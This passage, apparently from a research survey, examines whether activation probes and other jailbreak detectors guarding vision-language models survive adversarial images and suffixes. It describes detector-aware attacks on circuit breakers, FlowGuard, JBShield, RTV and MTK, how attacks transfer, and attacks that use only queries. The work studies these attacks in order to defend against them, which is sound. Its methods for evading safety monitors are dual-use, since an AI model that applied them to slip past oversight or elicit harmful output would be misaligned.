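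If the answers became useless, the first view would gain strong support. If they stayed useful, some activations would combine harmful output with a quiet probe, but pictures can't produce every activation, and perhaps no real picture could produce these. The model might also hold the same information in another direction and still use it, which would not help the developer because the probe measures only w. None of the studies described here included this test with a harmfulness probe and an adversarial image. Measured trade-offs between attack success and detection provide more direct evidence about real inputs.

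### Detection and classification are nearly equally hard

Researchers on image classifiers faced a similar problem years earlier. They found it very difficult to make a classifier label every slightly altered picture correctly, so many tried to detect and reject altered pictures instead. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection is not much easier.

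Suppose a detector labels ordinary pictures correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels everything within ε of them. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that gives the right label for changes up to ε/2. If the detector accepts the altered picture, the classifier uses its label. If not, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the altered picture for one that the detector accepts, and uses that picture's label. The search always succeeds, because the original picture is within range. The picture it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the detector correctly labels every picture it accepts within that distance.

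The search would take far too long in practice, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a similarly slow detector robust at ε. Being able to reject inputs therefore about doubles the perturbation budget a model can withstand.

This gives a way to check whether a detector's reported results are plausible. One detector had a reported accuracy of 75% at a given budget. The theorem implies that a classifier could then reach 75% accuracy at half that budget, but the best known classifier reached only 30%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 had reported results that implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Most had been tested only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many such detectors completely.

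The argument also applies, with small changes, to a guarded model. Say the system blocks an input if the model refuses or the probe flags it. Suppose it blocks harmful requests paired with any picture within ε of an ordinary one, and answers harmless requests paired with ordinary pictures. Someone could then use the system to classify inputs as harmful or harmless despite perturbations of up to ε/2. They would call an input harmless if the system did not block the same text with at least one picture within ε/2 of the original, and harmful otherwise.

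The theorem is no obstacle to a good defence if the harmful request is in the typed words, because a classifier can ignore the picture and so be unaffected by changes to its pixels. If the request is written in the picture or spoken, the classifier must recognize its content despite the perturbation. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the robust classifiers in Tramèr's comparison were right 55% of the time at a perturbation budget of 1/255 and 30% at 5/255. Those figures date from 2021, but they suggest that recognition would be even less reliable at budgets such as 16/255, which are common in jailbreak studies.

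The theorem also assumes a limit on how much the attacker can change the input, so it is of little use when the attacker doesn't care how the picture looks. Tramèr's check requires error rates at a fixed threshold, so he left out detectors whose results were given only as a single AUROC-type score. Most published results for HiddenDetect and LoD are in that form.

Tramèr's definition lets a detector reject any altered picture without penalty. The later *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) adds a penalty that depends on how much the picture has changed, which better fits an operator whose users send harmless but grainy photographs. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) describes the earlier evidence on rejection as mixed, but reports gains from combining rejection with transduction, in which a system adapts to the unlabelled inputs it is about to classify.

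### Defences that only hide the gradient

A guarded model may also seem safe because the attacker's gradient does not lead to the nearby inputs that would defeat it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on this effect. The researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the attack limits stated for each defence.

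Gradients can become useless when a step is not smooth, the defence adds randomness, or the computation is very long. Parts of a guarded model that can have this effect include image and speech tokenizers, added noise, and an alarm that outputs only yes or no. For example, a developer who had tried only the weaker of the two image attacks on Chameleon would have thought its tokenizer was a perfect defence.

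Even a simple probe can mislead in this way if the bound is calculated from the probability of harm instead of the score. For the request with a margin of 4, the probability is 98%. The probability curve is almost flat there, so its derivatives are about 57 times smaller than the score's. By this calculation, the probability can fall by at most 0.28, to about 70%, which is still above the threshold. The calculation from the score allows the score to fall by 16, which would take the probability almost to zero.

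Checking the derivatives at more images helps but doesn't give a guarantee. CLEVER, which estimates how much change a network can withstand, samples derivatives at many points near the original image. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that an estimate of a bound is not a bound, and that hidden gradients make the estimate too optimistic. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that random sampling will probably escape the region where the gradient is hidden, and that using raw scores avoids the flat part of the probability curve. Both replies are reasonable, but Goodfellow's objection still holds because a sample can always miss the steepest point.

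Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of hidden gradients. For example, query-only attacks may do better than white-box ones, or allowing larger perturbations may not raise the success rate. Another sign is an attack that succeeds less than 100% of the time with no limit on the perturbation, because an attacker who can change a picture completely should be able to get any label. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass all these checks and still depend on hidden gradients.

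The last sign is also harder to interpret when a probe guards the model. If harmful output depends on the feature the probe measures, eliciting that output conflicts with keeping the probe quiet, so the joint success rate could stay below 100% at any attack budget. A weak attack on a vulnerable system would produce the same result. A removal test on the probe's direction would help tell these cases apart because it does not depend on how good the attack is.

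## Tests in which the attacker takes the detector into account

The direct way to find out whether an image can draw out harmful output without triggering a probe is to search for one; derivatives can only suggest the answer. A detector-aware attacker does this search, using knowledge of the detector to design what most papers call an adaptive attack. The image tests described below used detectors that differ considerably from a text-trained probe. The closest evidence on whether protection learned from text carries over to images comes from circuit breakers, which are not detectors.

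### Circuit breakers trained only on text

To build circuit breakers, developers fine-tune a model on harmful exchanges and ordinary conversations. The training turns the model's activations on harmful exchanges until they are roughly at right angles to their original directions, while keeping its activations on ordinary conversations close to where they were. If the protected model starts a harmful reply, its activations no longer resemble those that would have produced the rest, and the reply tends to end in a refusal or nonsense.

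Rando and colleagues added circuit breakers to Chameleon-7B using only text. They then used white-box access to the protected model to make new images and GCG suffixes. As in their tests of the unprotected model, they did not limit the size of the image perturbations, and they replaced the image tokenizer with a smooth substitute. All figures are percentages of the same 80 requests.

| Input | Success without circuit breakers | Success with circuit breakers | Refusals with circuit breakers |
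|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.5 | 1.3 | 81.3 |
| Separate images, blended codes | 71.3 | 0.0 | 66.2 |
| Separate images, free vectors | 70.0 | 3.8 | 64.6 |
| Separate GCG suffixes | 63.8 | 10.0 | 37.5 |
| One image for all requests, free vectors | 72.5 | 10.0 | 53.8 |

A defence trained only on text stopped nearly all the images, and it stopped them at least as well as it stopped typed suffixes. One likely reason is that circuit breakers respond to the reply, which is text whatever form the request takes. Once Chameleon has written a few words of a harmful answer, its activations at those words probably resemble the ones in the training data, even if the image is unlike anything in that data. If so, the result is more encouraging for probes that score the reply token by token than for probes that score only the request.

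The protection also doesn't seem to depend on the model's ordinary refusal signal. Removing the refusal direction from the activations made the unprotected model comply with 81.3% of requests, but the protected model complied with only 5.0%. With the separate images, about a third of the protected model's replies were neither refusals nor harmful. Many of these replies were probably gibberish, which Rando and colleagues often saw from models with circuit breakers.

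The 0.0% is not a detection rate. A probe only monitors the model, so an attacker can defeat it by keeping its score below a threshold while the model works normally. Circuit breakers disrupt the computation that produces the harmful answer, so the attacker has to get a coherent answer despite that disruption. An image could fail to get a coherent answer and still keep a probe's score low.

The attack was also weaker than it might have been. The researchers optimized their images on the protected model, so the gradients reflected its changed weights, but they optimized only for harmful output and did not target the representations that circuit breakers redirect. The results in the table also suggest that the search stopped short. The single image worked on 8 of the 80 requests, while the separate images worked on none and on 3. Better separate images must have existed, because an attacker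 could have reused the single image for every request.

Circuit breakers did much worse in another test. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) cites a re-evaluation in which Schwinn and Geisler reached a 100% attack success rate on both publicly released models with circuit breakers. Their attack adjusted embedding vectors directly, as a soft prompt does, so an attack using a real image might succeed less often. Still, the result is a strong reason not to treat the figures for Chameleon as a property of the defence, since they may depend more on the attack used.

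### FlowGuard and the cost of looking ordinary

FlowGuard is a detector for vision-language models that Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026) presented in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*. It runs the guarded model three times on each input: once with the typed text alone, once with the picture and a neutral instruction, and once with the text and picture together. Each run gives a probability distribution over the first token of the reply. If these distributions are Pₜ, Pᵥ and P, FlowGuard calculates four numbers:

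- KL(P ‖ Pₜ), which measures how far the picture moves the prediction away from the one based on text alone
- KL(P ‖ Pᵥ), which measures how far the text moves it away from the one based on the picture alone
- 1 − JSD(Pₜ, Pᵥ), which measures how well the two separate predictions agree
- ½[H(Pₜ) + H(Pᵥ)] − H(P), which measures how much uncertainty disappears when the model has both

KL and JSD measure the difference between distributions, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty. FlowGuard fits an isolation forest to the values of these four numbers for 10,000 ordinary questions about photographs. An isolation forest is a collection of random decision trees that gives high scores to unusual points. FlowGuard blocks an input if the forest gives it a score above 0.5.

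Unlike a text-trained probe, FlowGuard therefore reads the model's output probabilities rather than its activations, and it was trained on harmless pictures with questions. Yeon and colleagues also fitted the same kind of anomaly detector to final-layer activations. They tested both detectors on LLaVA-1.5 with the image attack of Qi and colleagues, at ε = 16/255, which did not take any detector into account. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 51.0% of requests. The joint success rate was 32.5% with the activation detector and 6.1% with FlowGuard. The activation detector was trained without harmful examples, so its result is a poor guide to how a harmfulness probe would perform, but it shows that unusual activations are not always easy to detect.

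In the detector-aware test, the attacker knew how FlowGuard worked and could compute gradients through the guarded model. Yeon and colleagues tried four settings that gave increasing priority to making the attack look ordinary. The description of the test does not state the size of the perturbation budget.

| Priority on looking ordinary | Attack success rate before blocking | Average anomaly score | AUROC |
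|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 0.82 | 0.962 |
| Low | 88.2% | 0.76 | 0.918 |
| Medium | 42.1% | 0.61 | 0.781 |
| High | 6.8% | 0.48 | 0.518 |

No setting combined a success rate above 50% with an average score below the 0.5 threshold, so these figures do show a trade-off between success and stealth. Yeon and colleagues' conclusion that attackers can't have both is too strong, because some inputs may have scored below 0.5 even when the average was above it.

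The third row shows this. If the detector flags a share d of attacked inputs and a share f of harmless ones, the AUROC must be at least d(1 − f), because every flagged attack scores higher than every unflagged harmless input. Yeon and colleagues report a false positive rate of 2.4% at the default threshold. If that rate also applied here, the AUROC of 0.781 would limit d to at most 0.781 / 0.976, or about 80%, so at least a fifth of the attacked inputs would have gone unflagged. It is unknown whether these were the inputs that produced harmful output. If being flagged were unrelated to the attack's success, the joint success rate would be at least 8%, but the reported figures are consistent with anything from 0% to 42.1%.

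The attacker also had to use a stand-in for the isolation forest's score, which changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient. The stand-in was the distance from the average harmless input. The two measures can disagree badly because harmless inputs vary a lot, and the forest may score a point as ordinary even when it is far from their average. An attacker who minimizes the distance then sacrifices attack success to avoid a detection that would not have happened. As with other hidden gradients, failure of such an attack is weak evidence that no successful input exists.

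A better argument for some conflict between the two aims is that a picture must change the model's prediction for the reply, probably from the first token, to make it comply with a typed request it would otherwise refuse. That change raises the first of FlowGuard's four numbers. But ordinary pictures also change predictions, as when a user asks "what colour is the car?", so a high value isn't necessarily suspicious. The argument also applies only to a detector that compares the model's predictions with and without the picture, which a linear probe on one set of activations does not do.

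Yeon and colleagues also tested a combined attack on LLaVA-1.5, with 200 requests. They separately optimized a typed suffix and an image, with ε = 4/255 for the image, to push the model towards the same opening words, since text and image could then agree and look harmless. The attack succeeded on 86.4% of requests without a defence and on 11.2% with FlowGuard. The fourth number fell from an average of +0.42 on harmless inputs to −0.31 under the attack, because the distributions still differed in the tokens below the most likely one. Yeon and colleagues designed the attack around a suspected weakness in the detector but didn't optimize it against the detector's score, so it is a milder test than the other one.

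### A detector that sees only the input

In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) report the highest image success rates against a detector-aware defence. They studied prompts containing example exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. In their model of this attack, each harmful example adds to the log-odds that the guarded model will behave harmfully, and each harmless example subtracts from them.

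The defence uses a detector that gives each input a harmfulness score. If the score is low, the guarded model answers as usual, and if it is high, the system refuses. For scores in between, the system adds five harmless examples before the final request to steer the model back towards safe behaviour.

The detector is a separate classifier based on CLIP and does not read the guarded model's activations. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues trained it on 520 harmful inputs generated by GPT-5 and 520 ordinary questions about pictures. On inputs not designed to fool it, the detector missed 3.3% of harmful inputs and flagged 2.4% of harmless ones at a threshold of 0.5.

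The researchers then attacked the detector and the guarded model together. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests for which image attacks led to harmful output.

| Guarded model | No defence | Defence, ε = 0 | Defence, ε = 16 | Hardened detector, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 67.61 | 33.85 | 61.68 | 53.84 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 63.92 | 31.57 | 59.11 | 51.49 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.65 | 25.61 | 46.80 | 40.79 |
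| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 51.87 | 24.40 | 46.40 | 39.81 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 51.32 | 24.45 | 47.29 | 40.47 |

On Qwen3-VL-4B, the defence lowered the success rate by 32 points, and the detector-aware attack raised it again by about 28. Across the five models, the attack reversed between 66% and 85% of the defence's reduction, and between 47% and 62% when the detector was hardened. Even a small perturbation budget raised the success rate, which on Qwen3-VL-4B was 39.73% at ε = 2, 46.72% at ε = 4 and 53.61% at ε = 8. The defence had lost most of its effect by ε = 8, so Zhang, Mistry and colleagues are generous in describing this as graceful degradation.

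The images in the ε = 0 column are already perturbed. The column's values are identical to those in the main test of the defence, where the images carried perturbations of up to 16/255. The ε in this table therefore seems to measure only the further change aimed at the detector, presumably in steps of 1/255. An attacker restricted to a total change of 16/255 might do worse.

The attacker's level of access is also unclear. The paper calls the attack black-box but doesn't define the term for this test. In its experiments on closed models such as GPT-5.4, the term means that the researchers optimized images on another model, MiniGPT-4, and transferred them. All five models in the table have public weights, and the attacker optimized inputs to lower the detector's confidence. This could have involved many queries, a substitute detector or something closer to full access. If the attacker had only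 limited access, a white-box attacker could probably do better.

These success rates also differ from the joint success rate for a probe, because they count any harmful output that gets past the whole defence, whether or not the detector flagged the input. On Qwen3-VL-8B, before the detector-aware attack, the detector gave 0.3% of the image attacks a low score, 74.6% a middle score and 25.1% a high score. The model still gave harmful output for 25.61% of them. Nearly all of those failures therefore had middle or high scores, and happened because the harmless examples weren't enough to prevent harmful output. The rise at larger ε probably means that more attacks received low scores, but the paper gives no breakdown for those attacks.

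The result is a warning by analogy for text-trained probes, since a detector with an error rate of about 3% on ordinary tests lost most of its value once attackers targeted it. But a separate classifier may well be easier to attack than a probe, because changes that fool CLIP needn't affect the guarded model's answer at all. A probe reads activations that the model also uses to produce its answer, so changes that fool the probe are more likely to interfere with the answer the attacker wants.

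### Tests on typed text

White-box attacks have defeated several kinds of activation monitor on text models. Two studies from 2026 measured attack success and detection together, and also tested a replacement monitor that resisted attacks better.

Derya and Sunar re-examined JBShield, a detector that reads activations at the last token of a prompt. JBShield compares these activations with two directions obtained from typed prompts, one for a "toxic" concept and one for a "jailbreak" concept, and raises an alarm only if both resulting scores exceed their thresholds. Its developers had reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama-3-8B, even against attackers who tried to account for the detector.

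Derya and Sunar did much better with white-box access to the model and the detector, while controlling only a typed suffix. In their strongest setting, they tried 100 requests and obtained a candidate suffix for 88. Of these suffixes, 53.4% produced harmful output without an alarm, so the attack succeeded on 47 of the 100 requests. Across five settings, an average of 46.2% of suffixes succeeded. JBShield also has a component that steers the model's activations back towards refusal, and attacks on that version succeeded up to 30.7% of the time. Recalibrating the detector with between 10 and 50 examples didn't remove the weakness.

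In the strongest setting, the toxic score stayed below its threshold for all 88 suffixes, while the jailbreak score stayed above its threshold for all of them. Because the detector raised an alarm only when both scores were high, an attacker needed to lower only one. An alarm on either score would have caught all of these suffixes, but attackers would then have tried to lower both, which seems to be harder. When Derya and Sunar tried this, changes that lowered one score tended to raise the other. This conflict could protect a probe, but they observed it in a search over typed tokens. An image allows much finer adjustments and might avoid it.

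The same study also tested two weaker attacks. Suffixes aimed only at weakening refusal left the toxic score above its threshold 92.8% of the time, and just 6.1% of them produced harmful output without an alarm. Suffixes aimed only at lowering the toxic score, regardless of the model's answer, produced harmful output half the time. The second result fits the more worrying possibility that a single change can both evade the detector and weaken refusal. However, the study did not test arbitrary suffixes for comparison, so some of these harmful outputs may have had nothing to do with the score.

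Derya and Sunar's replacement is called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the activations align with refusal directions at several layers and token positions, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. It then calculates how far these numbers lie from those of known prompts, taking their usual variation into account:

d(x) = √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)]

Here f(x) is the list of 15 numbers, μ is its average over the known prompts and Σ is its covariance, which describes how the numbers vary together. RTV estimates μ and Σ from plain harmless and harmful prompts, without any jailbreaks. The attack that defeated JBShield had a median distance of 7.1, compared with 2.7 for both kinds of known prompt, and the AUROC was 0.99. When the researchers attacked RTV with full knowledge of it, their best joint success rate was 7%, and the attack took 13 times as much computation.

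That is a large improvement, but the defence's designers also designed the attack on it, and JBShield's developers had once reported 0% when they attacked their own defence. RTV would also need recalibrating before anyone could use it with images. It treats plain harmful requests as normal, leaves the model to refuse them, and flags inputs that differ from its calibration data. If that data contains only text, RTV could flag an ordinary photograph.

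MTK, the detector in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also follows a prompt through many layers. It has a reference collection of 800 harmless and 800 harmful typed prompts. At each layer, it ranks these by how close their activations are to the new prompt's and records the ranks of the nearest harmless ones. Harmless prompts tend to stay near other harmless prompts throughout, while jailbreaks tend to drift between the two groups from layer to layer. An isolation forest trained on harmless prompts flags this unusual pattern.

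The attackers again had white-box access and controlled a typed suffix. Against four earlier detectors that read activations or gradients, they reached average joint success rates of 0.60 on Llama 2 and 0.88 on Vicuna. One of these detectors, HiddenDetect, flagged 4% of attacks on Llama 2 and none on Vicuna, although it had separated some optimized images from harmless inputs almost perfectly when the attackers ignored it. Against MTK, the highest joint success rate in 27 settings on Llama 2 was 0.19.

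The 0.19 is less reassuring for two reasons. First, ranks change in jumps, so the attackers had to use stand-ins for MTK's score, as in the FlowGuard test. Second, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues calculated the joint rate by multiplying the attack success rate by the share of attacks that MTK missed. That is correct if they measured detection only on successful attacks. If they also included failed attacks, the true joint rate could be quite different. In one setting, the attack success rate was 0.38 and the detection rate was 0.52, so the product is 0.18, but the true rate could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.38.

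MTK also did well on pictures, with average AUROCs of 0.940 on LLaVA-1.6 and 0.924 on Qwen-VL-Chat. However, these attacks didn't take the detector into account. The researchers also replaced the text reference prompts with pairs of pictures and text, so the test doesn't show whether the text version would have worked.

Some of the apparent robustness of RTV and MTK may come from the difficulty of searching over text tokens, which increases when the attack must also evade a detector. An attacker with an image can avoid that difficulty by following a gradient through the model, so the low rates for RTV and MTK may overstate their robustness to image attacks. The circuit breaker results are a reason for caution here, since images did no better than suffixes against that defence, but those images were not designed to evade it.

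### Which tests come closest

A direct test would give an attacker white-box access to both the model and a text-trained probe, limit the attack to an image or recording, and report how often a single input defeats both. None of the tests described here does all of this.

| Test | Text-trained probe | Image or audio input | White-box access | Joint success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers, Rando and colleagues | No; trained on text, but changes the model | Image | Yes | No probe to evade |
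| FlowGuard, Yeon and colleagues | No; reads output probabilities | Image | To the model, with a stand-in for the detector | Not given for the detector-aware test |
| CLIP-based detector, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues | No; separate classifier | Image | Described as black-box | Only for the defence as a whole |
| JBShield, Derya and Sunar | Yes | No | Yes | 53.4% of suffixes, or 47 of 100 requests |
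| RTV, Derya and Sunar | Nearly; fitted on text, but flags unusual prompts | No | Yes | 7% |
| MTK, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues | Nearly; fitted on text, but flags unusual prompts | No | To the model, with stand-ins for the detector | At most 0.19, calculated from two rates |

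## What access an attacker needs, and whether attacks carry over to other models

Most of the tests described so far gave the attacker the guarded model's weights, but real attackers often have less access. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers don't need an attack, because they can leave out the probe and the model will still answer. An image that evades a probe is therefore useful only against a model that someone else runs, such as an online service.

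### Four kinds of access

| What the attacker has | Typical case | What the attacker can calculate |
|---|---|---|
| The host's weights and probe | An insider or a thief, or a host that uses a public model with a public probe | Gradients for both the harmful output and the probe's score |
| The host's weights but not its probe | A host that adds a private probe to an unmodified open-weight model | Gradients for the harmful output, and a guess at the probe's |
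| The weights of a similar model | A host that has privately fine-tuned an open-weight model or trained its own | Gradients on the similar model only |
| Queries only | A closed commercial service | No gradients, only estimates based on the service's responses |

Full access gives the attacker the best chance, so it is the right setting for a developer to test the worst case. An attacker who has only a similar model depends on transfer, where an image optimized on that model also works on the target.

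### How rarely ordinary images transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 open models, many of which combined the same few image encoders and language models in different ways. With white-box access, they optimized images to make a model comply with many different harmful requests. They optimized each image either on one of 30 individual models or jointly on one of three groups of eight models. Claude 3 Opus then scored how harmful and helpful the replies were.

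Every image worked on the models it was made for, but almost none worked on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model. Optimizing on eight models took about as many steps as optimizing on one and didn't improve transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the reason may be the number of possible images. There are about 10^1,900,000 at the size they used, so many could work on eight particular models but not on a ninth.

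The attacks transferred partially, and only between very similar models. In one test, two models started from identical weights, but one was trained on extra data. An image made on the other model raised the score of the model with extra training data from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made on. Further training on the same data also weakened the attack. An image made after one pass through the data gave a score of about 40% on the model after three passes, where the score without an attack was about 30%.

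Images optimized on eight models closely related to the target scored much higher, near the maximum. Even these images failed on a model whose developers had first trained the connection between image encoder and language model separately, so a different connection seems to be enough to stop an image from working. Schaeffer and colleagues report that they failed to find transferable images despite serious efforts, but they don't claim that none exist.

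Rando and colleagues got a similar result with images optimized on Chameleon-7B. The images succeeded on 0% of requests to Chameleon-30B and on 10.0% of requests to a version of LLaVA-1.6, compared with 8.8% without an attack, a difference of one request out of 80. GCG suffixes succeeded on as many as 41.3% of requests to LLaVA-1.6 but only 6.3% of requests to Chameleon-30B, and one suffix had a slightly lower success rate on LLaVA-1.6 than no attack.

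One of the two kinds of image had already stopped working on Chameleon-7B itself under the real tokenizer, so we can learn little about transfer from its failure on other models and more from the failure of the other kind.

### Why text transfers better

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer et al., 2025) explains the difference with a simple model. A network turns an input x into a vector φ(x) and outputs w·φ(x). A second network rotates both the vector and the weights in the same way, so the two networks give the same output for every input. Any change to x therefore affects both outputs equally. But adding the same change δ directly to each network's vector shifts the first output by w·δ and the second by w·(Qδ), where Q is the rotation.

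If Q is random and δ is the best choice against the first network, the second shift is typically about √(2/(πH)) times the size of the first, or 1.2% for H = 4,096. The second shift is as likely to go in the wrong direction as in the right one.

On this account, all models share text as an input, but each converts images into vectors in its own way, so an image acts more like a direct change to those vectors. The experiments broadly fit this account. Soft prompts made on one language model mostly failed on independently trained ones but often worked across 13 closely related versions of a Llama 3 model. The average cosine similarity between two models' activations for the same text was above 0.9 among the related versions and below 0.05 between independent models. By contrast, text suffixes made on pairs of vision-language models sometimes worked on every request to another model and sometimes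 failed completely.

Pixels are also an input that all models share, so by the same proof an adversarial image would transfer perfectly between two models that respond identically to every picture. The proof therefore doesn't show that adversarial images should be grouped with direct changes to the vectors. The measurements by Gupta and colleagues are better evidence for that grouping. Immediately after the projector, no two of the models they compared had similar vectors for the same pictures, although the vectors of models built on the same language model had become similar again by the last layer.

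### Images designed to transfer

More recent attacks have done better. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* describes a single image optimized on Qwen2-VL-7B to work on other models. The image didn't have to resemble an ordinary picture. The attack also adds wording to the request, so it is more useful to compare the full attack with that wording alone. The table gives success rates, in percent, on a standard list of harmful requests.

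| Target model | No attack | Added text only | Added text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B (source of the image) | 0.4 | 10.2 | 72.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9 | 10.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 35.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4 | 91.2 | 92.9 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1 | 2.1 | 30.0 |

On LLaVA-1.6, the text accounted for nearly all of the attack's success. On Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.1V, the text had almost no effect by itself, so the attack's success there must have depended on the image. This is good evidence that an image can transfer between separately trained models. The study also supports the earlier finding about ordinary attacks. UMK succeeded on 70.0% of requests to Qwen2-VL-7B but averaged only 5.2% on five other models, slightly less than the 6.0% without an attack.

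The evidence on commercial models is weaker. The new attack raised the success rate from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1-nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. These percentages are consistent with about 50 requests per model, which would make each increase five to seven requests. The researchers left out the most harmful requests, and the comparison doesn't separate the image's effect from the text's. All three models are small and no longer new, and in tests on open models the attack generally transferred less well to larger models.

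*Defense-to-Attack* (2025) reports higher success rates on a commercial Gemini model. Attacks using perturbations made on open models succeeded 38% to 53% of the time on three sets of requests, compared with less than 5% for an unmodified attack. The attack has other components, so the perturbed image may account for only part of the increase.

Image jailbreaks can therefore transfer to other models, though ordinary ones rarely do. Images designed for transfer can work on a substantial share of requests, at least on small models. Against a guarded model, a transferred image must both elicit harmful output and keep the probe score low, and these studies measured only whether the harmful output transferred.

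### Private versions of a public model

A host that fine-tunes a public model is an easier target than one that trains its own. In *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used white-box access to the public Qwen2-VL-7B to make images, then tested them on private versions of the model with extra safety training. The attacker knew nothing about this training and could not query the private versions while making the images. Neither kind of image in the table had a perturbation limit.

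| What the host retrained | Ordinary image (%) | Attack designed for transfer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Language model | 43.1 | 93.1 |
| Language model and projector | 46.3 | 92.6 |
| Language model and image encoder | 0.0 | 89.2 |
| Everything | 0.0 | 86.5 |

A host that tested only ordinary images might conclude that retraining the image encoder had solved the problem. The percentages count replies that began with the attacker's chosen phrase and contained no standard refusal words, so they may overstate how often the model gave useful help with harmful requests. This attack also added text to the request, but in a separate test without that text, the image still raised the share of toxic continuations from 15.1% to 58.2% on the fully retrained model. The attack transferred poorly to GPT-4o and even to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same family.

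### Attacks that use only queries

*Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (Guan, Jin and Wang, 2026) optimized images without computing gradients through the target model, using up to 50,000 forward passes per image on three older open models. The success rates below are percentages, given as unweighted averages over four categories of harmful request. The hours are for one data-centre GPU.

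| Model | No attack | ε = 16/255 | ε = 32/255 | ε = 64/255 | No limit | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 22 | 63 | 76 | 74 | 86 | 10 |
| LLaVA | 28 | 49 | 52 | 59 | 73 | 19 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 36 | 60 | 66 | 80 | 78 | 30 |

On 100 other requests, with no perturbation limit, the rates were 83%, 73% and 60%. A second set of timings in the same paper is about twice as long, at 22 to 55 hours, while a white-box attack takes 3 to 9 hours. The MiniGPT-4 rates without an attack are identical in all four categories to those Qi and colleagues published in 2023, so the increases for that model may partly reflect a different way of judging replies.

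The attacker also needs the probability that the model assigns to a chosen harmful text, which a service that returns only written replies doesn't provide. The results therefore don't show that someone could carry out the attack through an ordinary chat window.

Guan and colleagues also report strong transfer, but their LLaVA results make this doubtful. The share of LLaVA's continuations that were toxic rose from 9.2% to between 61.4% and 61.6%, whichever of the three models the image was made on. If the optimization were responsible, an image made on LLaVA itself should have raised toxicity more than the others did. Perhaps any heavily altered picture has this effect on LLaVA. A test with random noise of the same strength could check this.

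### Rate limits, resizing and compression

A rate limit could make query-only optimization very slow. If each forward pass needs one request and the host accepts 1,000 images a day from an account, 50,000 passes would take 50 days. The host might also notice thousands of nearly identical images. However, attackers can spread their requests over many accounts, and a rate limit hardly affects a transferred image, because the attacker makes it elsewhere and sends only the finished file.

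Resizing and compression alter the pixels before the model processes them, which probably breaks many adversarial images that weren't made to withstand such changes, since rounding pixel values alone stopped some of the attacks described earlier. But attackers who expect a change can often allow for it, as they did with rounding. The image made on Qwen2-VL-7B for transfer was also designed to tolerate moderate shifting, rotation and resizing.

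Compression could also hinder query-only attacks, which work by comparing the model's responses to very similar images. If compression removes the difference between two images, the attacker learns nothing from comparing them. Larger differences would survive but give a rougher estimate of how to change the image, so the attack would probably need more queries, though it is unclear how many.

### Does it help to keep the probe secret?

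If a host adds a private probe to a public model, an attacker can train a substitute probe on that model and look for an image that keeps the substitute's score low. Suppose both probes use activations from the same layer and position, and their weight vectors, w for the host's probe and v for the substitute, have equal length. If the image moves the activation along −v far enough to lower the substitute's score by b, the host's score falls by b · cos(v, w).

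Suppose the host's score has to fall by 4, as in the earlier example. The substitute's score must fall by 5 if the cosine between the two directions is 0.8, and by 20 if it is 0.2. If the directions were unrelated, the substitute's score would typically have to fall by roughly 300, and secrecy would be a strong protection. Real images also move activations in other directions, which can raise or lower the host's score further.

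Two linear probes fitted in the same way to the same data should be almost identical, so the cosine between two developers' probes could be high if both rely on the same public lists of harmful requests. But different layers, token positions or training examples can lower it a great deal. For example, Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 were nearly perpendicular. Two probes that classify typed text the same way may also classify images differently, because neither was trained on images.

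Gupta and colleagues measured cosines above 0.9, which suggest that a substitute trained on a public model could still be useful against a host's fine-tuned version. But they compared whole activations, not probe directions, and activations can be similar because of large components unrelated to harm. None of the studies described here trained two harmfulness probes separately and tested whether an image that evaded one also evaded the other. A developer could run this test with little compute by training several probes on different data.

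Secrecy also helps less if attackers can keep trying finished images on the real service. Suppose each image made with a substitute probe independently has a 10% chance of producing harmful output without an alarm. An attacker who tries ten images would then have a 65% chance of at least one success. If the host suspended an account after three failed attempts, that chance would drop to 27% per account.

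## Defences that could keep a probe informative under attack

Secrecy does not stop an attacker who can keep trying, so a developer also needs defences that work when the attacker knows about them. A useful defence either limits how far an image or recording can move the probe's score, or makes it harder to get a harmful answer while keeping the score low.

### At the input

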